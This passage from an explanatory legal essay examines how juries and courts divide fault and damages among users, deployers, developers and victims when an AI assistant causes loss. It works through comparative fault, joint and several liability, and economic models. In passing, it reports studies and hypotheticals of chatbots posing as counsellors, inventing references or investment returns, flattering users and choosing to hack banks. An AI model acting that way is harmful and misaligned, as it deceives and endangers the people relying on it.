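Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, with 159 people in the final sample, added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Henry's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it properly. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36.

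Without a developer in the story, that second Henry had received a blame rating of 50. His rating as a cause also fell, from 51 to 38, while the AI's ratings did not change significantly. The fall is surprising because the new story also said he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which should have made him look worse. When Henry had ordered the crime, the developer's presence did not significantly reduce his blame or causal rating.

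If the lifeguard example is right, one person's carelessness alone shouldn't reduce another's blame. Participants may have had a better reason to blame the user less, since a user can fairly expect a developer to have tested its product. On that reasoning, Modelco's silence about its tests would reduce Dana's blame if she meant no harm.

The pattern looks less principled in the fifth study, where the researchers described the AI to 160 new participants as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame fell to 28 in the version where the AI chose the method, although he had done nothing different and the story had added no other careless person. Dana's lawyers would therefore have a reason to describe the assistant's inner workings at length. However, these comparisons are between separate groups, and participants in the fourth and fifth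 studies averaged about eight or nine years older than those in the second, so part of the difference may come from who took part.

### Who answers for a manipulative chatbot?

None of these stories involves a chatbot manipulating its own user. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven such situations. For each, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one, and the interviewer asked whom they held responsible for any manipulation they saw.

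Their answers depended on the kind of manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it apparently made up academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. People may hold a company less responsible for an apparent malfunction than for a role someone seems to have designed. Pitchline might prefer comparison with the second case, because invented returns are more like invented references than like a false professional identity.

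Six participants held the user responsible when the chatbot flattered someone excessively. One said that users "just blindly trust" the model. Shi and colleagues found that people who noticed a manipulation and saw it as deceptive often blamed deliberate design, while those who missed it or thought it normal more often blamed the model or the user. If that holds more widely, a company could attract less blame by manipulating people more subtly, which a sensible rule would discourage.

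A disclaimer could also shield the company from some blame. One participant thought both the company and the model were responsible, but that the disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". Pitchline gave up some of that protection when it switched off its warning. The study had only 34 participants, all young and most of them students or recent graduates, so it is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each opinion is.

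### The case nobody has put to a jury

None of the four research teams asked people to judge an AI that manipulates one person on another's behalf, and none separated Pitchline's role from Modelco's. The company in the mock-juror experiment had both built and deployed the system, Hou and colleagues offered "developer or deployer" as a single choice, and Carro and Lagnado included a developer but no separate deployer. A closer test would give jurors Ruth's case and vary one fact at a time, such as whether Dana read the messages or whether Modelco shared its test results. It should also let the jurors deliberate, because participants in these studies answered alone and real jurors have to persuade each other.

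Even a perfect experiment would show only what people think. Ruth would not be more careless just because most jurors blamed her for trusting an invented figure. Some of the patterns found so far would be hard to defend as principles, such as blaming a user less because someone has described the software in two parts. But courts can't ignore these intuitions, because they ask jurors to decide what reasonable care requires. A judge could tell the jury whose conduct to consider and whether the company is responsible for what its software did. The mock jurors were told only that the AI could not be assigned fault, so their answers don't show whether a clearer instruction would have stopped the leakage.

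## How is shared fault turned into shares of the bill?

Once a jury sets the percentages, the court uses them to work out who pays whom. Suppose Ruth's jury finds Dana 60 percent at fault, Pitchline 20 percent, Modelco 10 percent and Ruth herself 10 percent. Suppose, for now, that Dana was careless rather than dishonest, and that Ruth has a valid negligence claim against all three. Depending on the state, Ruth could recover most of her $100,000 or none of it.

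### What Ruth's own 10 percent costs her

Most American states use *comparative fault*, which reduces the victim's compensation by her percentage of the fault. Ruth is 10 percent at fault, so she can recover $90,000 of the $100,000.

A few states, including Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, keep an older rule called *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who was at all at fault recovers nothing. Because Ruth failed to check the figures, she would recover nothing there, and the other three would save $90,000.

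Many comparative-fault states compromise by refusing compensation only to victims whose share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. Ruth's share is well below that. The dieter in the mock-juror experiment, to whom jurors assigned an average of 64.3 percent of the fault, would have received nothing under such a rule and $35,700 without it.

### When Dana can't pay

Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. Dana owes $60,000, Pitchline $20,000 and Modelco $10,000. If Dana has no money, Ruth gets $30,000 from the other two and bears 70 percent of the loss, although the jury found her 10 percent at fault.

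Under *joint and several liability*, Ruth can collect the full $90,000 from any of the three. If she chooses Modelco, it can seek *contribution* from the others, meaning repayment of $60,000 from Dana and $20,000 from Pitchline. If all three are solvent, each pays the same as under several liability. If Dana is broke, the two companies must cover her $60,000.

American courts usually divide such a shortfall in proportion to fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a California case in which two solvent defendants with 10 and 40 percent of the fault owed 20 and 80 percent of the bill. By the same method, Pitchline would pay $60,000 and Modelco $30,000.

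Modelco would pay three times its share, which looks harsh. The usual defence is that the 10 percent measures Modelco's fault relative to other people's, not how much of the loss it caused. If Ruth paid because of the invented returns, the model's tendency to invent figures helped to cause all of her loss.

A third rule spreads Dana's share among all the other parties, including Ruth. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute quoted in *Department of Transportation v. Thrasher*, courts reallocate an uncollectible share among the other parties, "including a claimant at fault". Ruth, Pitchline and Modelco have 10, 20 and 10 points of fault, so Ruth bears 10/40 of Dana's $60,000, which is $15,000. She recovers $90,000 − $15,000 = $75,000, of which Pitchline pays $50,000 and Modelco $25,000.

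Brewer describes this as making joint liability less harsh. Zavos argues that comparative fault itself calls for it, because everyone who remains, on both sides of the lawsuit, was partly to blame. One objection is that Ruth failed only to protect herself, while the companies put someone else in danger.

Some states impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold such as 50 percent. This doesn't help Ruth, because the only defendant above the threshold is Dana, who can't pay.

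| Rule | Ruth recovers if all can pay | Ruth recovers if Dana can't | Pitchline then pays | Modelco then pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Reallocation, Ruth included | $90,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50 percent | $90,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
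| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Liability can also depend on the kind of loss. According to White and Williams' chart of state rules, *Joint and Several Liability*, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for noneconomic ones, such as grief. This rule favours Ruth, whose loss is purely economic. It is worse for parents whose main claim is for the loss of a child's company.

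### If Dana committed fraud

If Dana knew the scheme was worthless, her percentage of the fault no longer limits what she owes. Justia's *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* summarises a case in which sheriff's deputies knelt on a man named Burley, who lost consciousness and died ten days later. According to CaseBriefsCo's *BB v. County of Los Angeles*, the jury put 40 percent of the fault on Burley and 20 percent on each of two deputies, and set noneconomic damages at $8 million. The trial court ordered the negligent deputy to pay $1.6 million, but ordered the deputy who had committed battery, an intentional wrong, to pay the whole $8 million. An appeals court reduced the $8 million order, and the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2020.

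By the same reasoning, Dana would owe Ruth the full $100,000, with nothing taken off for Ruth's carelessness. Even in a contributory negligence state, where Ruth could normally recover nothing from the careless companies, she could normally recover the full amount from Dana for fraud.

But a larger debt is not necessarily easier to collect. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, notes that standard liability insurance mostly excludes harm the policyholder causes on purpose. Bankruptcy doesn't wipe out debts for intentional wrongs, so Ruth could pursue Dana for years, but she could collect only from what Dana later earns or inherits.

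There is more disagreement about how the fraud affects the companies' shares. Bublick found that most courts that considered the question refused to weigh one defendant's negligence against another's intentional wrong, while a growing minority allowed it. Her leading example, *Brandon v. County of Richardson*, shows how much this comparison can reduce what a negligent defendant owes. Two men raped a young Nebraskan, who reported it to the county sheriff. The sheriff made no arrests, and within a week the men killed the victim. The trial court found the county negligent but assigned 85 percent of the $80,000 in noneconomic damages to the killers. After a further 1 percent reduction for the victim's supposed negligence, the county owed $17,360.97, including some economic damages. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed the division.

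The same thing could happen to Ruth. Suppose jurors were so angry at Dana's fraud that they assigned Dana 90 percent of the fault, Pitchline 6, Modelco 3 and Ruth 1. Under several liability, the companies would owe $9,000 between them instead of $30,000, even though they had behaved no better.

Washington State tries to separate the damages caused by negligence from the rest. After a car accident in 1989, Maria Tegman hired Richard McClellan to handle her injury claim, wrongly believing he was a lawyer. He settled the claim without telling her, forged her signature and put the $35,000 in his own bank account. Lorinda Noble, a qualified lawyer who had worked for him for about six months, knew he wasn't a lawyer and never warned Tegman. The trial court made Noble jointly liable for $15,067.25. In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), a majority of the Supreme Court of Washington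 sent the case back, holding that negligent defendants are jointly liable only for the damages that negligence caused.

This separation seems difficult in Ruth's case, though the majority expected little trouble because juries already divide responsibility for a single injury. Ruth made one payment, and nobody can tell which dollars she lost through Dana's fraud and which through the missing warning. A court would probably use the percentages of fault instead and attribute $40,000 to negligence. Washington's statute also makes negligent defendants jointly liable only to a plaintiff who wasn't at fault. If Ruth were blameless, she could collect the whole $40,000 from either company. Because she is 10 percent at fault, she gets $20,000 from Pitchline and $10,000 from Modelco.

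The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the successor to the summary of American law mentioned earlier, is more generous to some victims. A defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. Bublick gives the Restatement's example of a driver who deliberately rams a car whose faulty airbag fails to inflate. The carmaker pays only its own share, because airbags guard against accidents in general. She objects that the carmaker pays less because a criminal was also involved, when it would have paid for the whole injury if the car had skidded on ice into a tree.

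Modelco resembles the carmaker, since its tests showed a general tendency to invent figures. Pitchline's position is less clear. It could argue that the warning was meant to prevent software errors, while Ruth could argue that it was meant to prevent false claims, regardless of who wanted them made. In any case, Ruth couldn't count on this rule, because the Restatement allows courts to set its rules aside for purely financial losses from fraud.

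The Restatement's rule fits the lawsuits over shootings much better. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have protected them from exactly the kind of attack that happened. If they won under that rule, OpenAI would have to cover the killer's share as well as its own. California law may be less favourable to them. *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) notes a 1991 appeals decision, *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter*, that let negligent defendants reduce their liability by attributing fault to an intentional attacker. Under that decision, OpenAI might owe only a small part of the damages for grief. The reduction would probably not apply if OpenAI were found to have intentionally aided the attack, so the plaintiffs have a reason to keep that claim even though it is harder to prove.

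### Adding the assistant's share to Pitchline's

Another shortfall arises when jurors assign part of the fault to the AI system itself, because the system has no money and its share goes unpaid. *Vicarious liability* can cover such a shortfall by making an employer pay the whole share of an employee who did wrong at work, in addition to its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint liability.

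Suppose Ruth's jurors first assigned 20 percent of the fault to the assistant, 10 to Ruth, 50 to Dana, 15 to Pitchline and 5 to Modelco. If a court treated the assistant like Pitchline's employee, Pitchline's share would rise from 15 to 35 percent and Ruth's would stay at 10. If the jurors instead removed the assistant's share and scaled the others up to total 100 percent, Pitchline would have 18.75 percent and Ruth 12.5. Under several liability, if Dana had no money, Ruth would recover $40,000 with the first method and $25,000 with the second.

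*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) objects that the doctrine presupposes an employee whose actions the employer has a right to control, and that an AI system can't be an employee because it isn't a person. It adds that a company may lack the necessary control over an autonomous system. The first objection is sound, so courts would have to extend the rule by analogy. The objection about control is weaker for Pitchline, which can read every message, limit what the assistant talks about and stop it instantly, as few employers can with a salesman. A harder problem is that Dana was also directing the assistant, so a court would have to decide whose employee it most resembled.

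*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents operate through special companies, called A-corps. Ruth could then sue the assistant's own company. Its owners would have limited liability, although courts can sometimes hold owners liable under existing doctrines, and the article allows for stronger employer-style liability if experience shows a need. Unless its owners can be held liable or it must hold enough money or insurance, an A-corp could become another defendant that can't pay.

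### Paying without proof of fault

*Strict liability* makes the percentages less important. If a court held Pitchline strictly liable for a defective assistant and made it pay the whole loss, Ruth wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and nobody would have to compare Pitchline's conduct with Dana's.

The classic argument for this is that a manufacturer can spread the cost over every sale. It comes from Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Ruth can't spread her loss over anybody, but if Pitchline had 10,000 customers a year and one of them caused a loss like hers, Pitchline could cover it by charging each customer $10 more.

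In practice, courts often still assign percentages under strict liability. Washington's statute, for example, counts strict liability as a form of "fault" and includes it when dividing responsibility. A court may also reduce the award for the victim's carelessness, and two strictly liable companies still have to divide the bill between themselves. American product liability would be little help to Ruth anyway, because her loss is purely financial.

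### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The rules so far divide a loss that has already happened, but economists are more interested in how that division affects future losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law (1987) and places liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the least cost.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends in a $100,000 loss like Ruth's, so the expected loss is $10 per conversation. Suppose also that Pitchline could prevent the loss by blocking unchecked figures, at a cost of $3 per conversation. Dana could prevent it by reading the messages, which would take $8 worth of her time, and Ruth could prevent it by paying an accountant $200. Pitchline should install the block, because it costs less than the other precautions and less than the expected loss.

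Several liability gives Pitchline no reason to pay for the block. If it is careless and bears 20 percent of the fault, it expects to pay $20,000 once in 10,000 conversations, or $2 per conversation, which is less than the block costs. Under joint liability with a penniless Dana, it expects to pay $6 per conversation, which is more than the block costs. Bublick cites a more general result by the economists Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz. If courts set the required standard of care correctly, joint liability always leads to efficient precautions, but several liability generally doesn't. She also cites an opposing argument that making a negligent defendant pay for everything deters too much. That worry is strongest when companies can't tell in advance how much care a court will demand.

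The cheapest precaution can also be one taken further up the supply chain. Retraining the model might cost Modelco far more than Pitchline's block would cost, but it would protect the customers of every company that uses the model. Often no single party can take every precaution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that if several parties could each reduce the harm, any party with no liability will do too little.

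### A model of developer and user liability

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this problem mathematically for a developer and a user. The user, who might be a doctor or an engineer, chooses between a safe action and a risky one that benefits them but may badly harm someone else. An AI system advises the user on which to choose. With probability *p*, the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is correct half the time by luck. Overall, its advice is correct with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2.

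The user can pay to check the advice, which exposes only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but the user can't see how much it has spent. In the version of Ruth's case where Dana is merely careless, Dana roughly corresponds to the user, Modelco to the developer and Ruth to the third party.

If the user is liable for all of the harm, the user checks whenever checking is worth the effort. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because users won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see and the developer never pays for the harm.

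If the developer is liable, it does invest in improving the system. Let *q* be the chance that the risky choice is in fact dangerous, and *H* the harm. When the user follows favourable advice without checking, the developer expects to pay *q*(1 − *p*)*H*/2, so raising *p* by one percentage point saves it *qH*/200. In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical example, *q* is 0.3 and *H* is 20, so each point saves 0.03. The developer keeps improving the system until the next point would cost more than it saves.

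A user who can pass liability to the developer often checks the AI's output too little. But better checking can lead to less accurate AI, because it weakens the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. If users catch 80 percent of hallucinations, each added point of accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much as it would if they caught none.

User liability produces the most total benefit only when the system is good enough to be worth using but too unreliable to trust without checking. With the numbers from the example, this holds when *p* starts between about 0.14 and 0.65. Above 0.65, developer liability produces more total benefit. So the best rule may change as AI improves, perhaps within a few years.

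De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the user liable unless they checked. This rule encourages checking, but people sometimes check too much, just to shift the liability. It also requires proof that the user checked. Pitchline's records might show that Dana opened the conversation, but not whether she thought about the figures.

Under the model, user liability alone would be enough if users could see how accurate each system was, because they would pay more for a safer one. Modelco prevented them from seeing this if it withheld its test results.

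The model's biggest weakness in Ruth's case is that it assumes everyone can pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), who found that it may be desirable to make manufacturers pay whatever careless users can't. Joint liability does much the same when Dana is broke. The model also leaves out anything the victim could do to prevent the harm, so it can't show whether Ruth should have checked.

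### Safety testing, insurance and small firms

A company can have reasons to invest in safety even if victims can't sue it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. Only the firms pay for accidents, but they will pay higher fees for a safer model, so the provider benefits from improving it. It may still invest too little, because it captures only part of the benefit when it bargains over fees. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that making the provider directly liable leads to a similar outcome. Companies that bargain over a price can shift liability between them by adjusting that price.

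The type of liability also affects whether companies look for faults. In a negligence case, Modelco's test results are evidence that it could foresee the harm. Modelco might therefore run fewer tests, although a court could find that careless too. Under strict liability, it has less to gain from not knowing, because it pays for a defect whether or not it knew about it and saves money by finding it early.

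Insurers could reinforce these incentives by requiring tests or charging lower premiums for safer systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if insurers are very effective at reducing certain harms, that is one reason to make AI developers more liable for those harms.

Liability deters a small firm less when the firm can't pay the full judgment. If Modelco has only $15,000 and no insurance, a judgment for $90,000 deters it no more than one for $15,000. Joint liability then gives a larger partner a reason to ask for proof of insurance or to avoid small suppliers. In Tsoy's model, strict minimum safety standards never reduce investment in safety, but they can lower profits enough to delay adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes perfect enforcement, so it is a better guide to the direction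 of these effects than to their size.

### Joint liability for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislatures make generative AI an exception to several liability. When two or more parties deploy or use such a system without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single, indivisible harm, each would be liable for all the damages. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability in negligence cases, keep joint liability for certain kinds of pollution. The EU's new product liability rules also allow joint liability.

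If Dana was careless and had no money, the proposal would raise Ruth's recovery from $30,000 to $90,000 in a state with several liability. As worded, the exception covers deployers and users, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the split between developer and deployer mainly to contracts. Read literally, the exception would leave Modelco owing only its own $10,000, while Pitchline would owe its own $20,000 plus Dana's $60,000. That is hard to justify if Modelco hid its test results.

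The proposal would also burden ordinary users, even though the deployer is usually richer. If the deployer went bankrupt, as Character Technologies did in October 2026, a user who owned a house and was only slightly at fault could have to pay the company's share. A legislature could avoid this by applying joint liability only to businesses. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small AI companies would face higher costs and might innovate more slowly, but they expect better safeguards and insurance to make up for this. Their experiment is some evidence that jurors wouldn't invent fault just to make a solvent company pay, though it can't show what would happen to small firms.

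Because the exception covers only unintentional harm, it wouldn't apply if Dana was a fraudster, and Ruth might again get only $30,000 from the companies. Oddly, she would be better protected against a careless promoter than against a dishonest one, unless her state had another rule that made the companies cover Dana's share.

Joint liability also can't undo every kind of blame leakage, but it does protect Ruth when blame shifts from Pitchline to Dana. Suppose jurors move 15 points from Pitchline to Dana, leaving Pitchline with 5 percent and Dana with 75. Under several liability, if Dana had no money, Ruth's recovery would fall from $30,000 to $15,000. Under the proposal, Ruth still gets $90,000, because Pitchline must cover Dana's share however large it is.

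If the 15 points move to Ruth instead, her share rises from 10 to 25 percent. The court subtracts her share before deciding who must pay the rest, so she can recover at most $75,000, even from a rich defendant. Fault shifted to the victim alone in 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. In a contributory negligence state, moving a single point to a blameless victim would defeat the whole claim, leaving no damages to which joint liability could apply.
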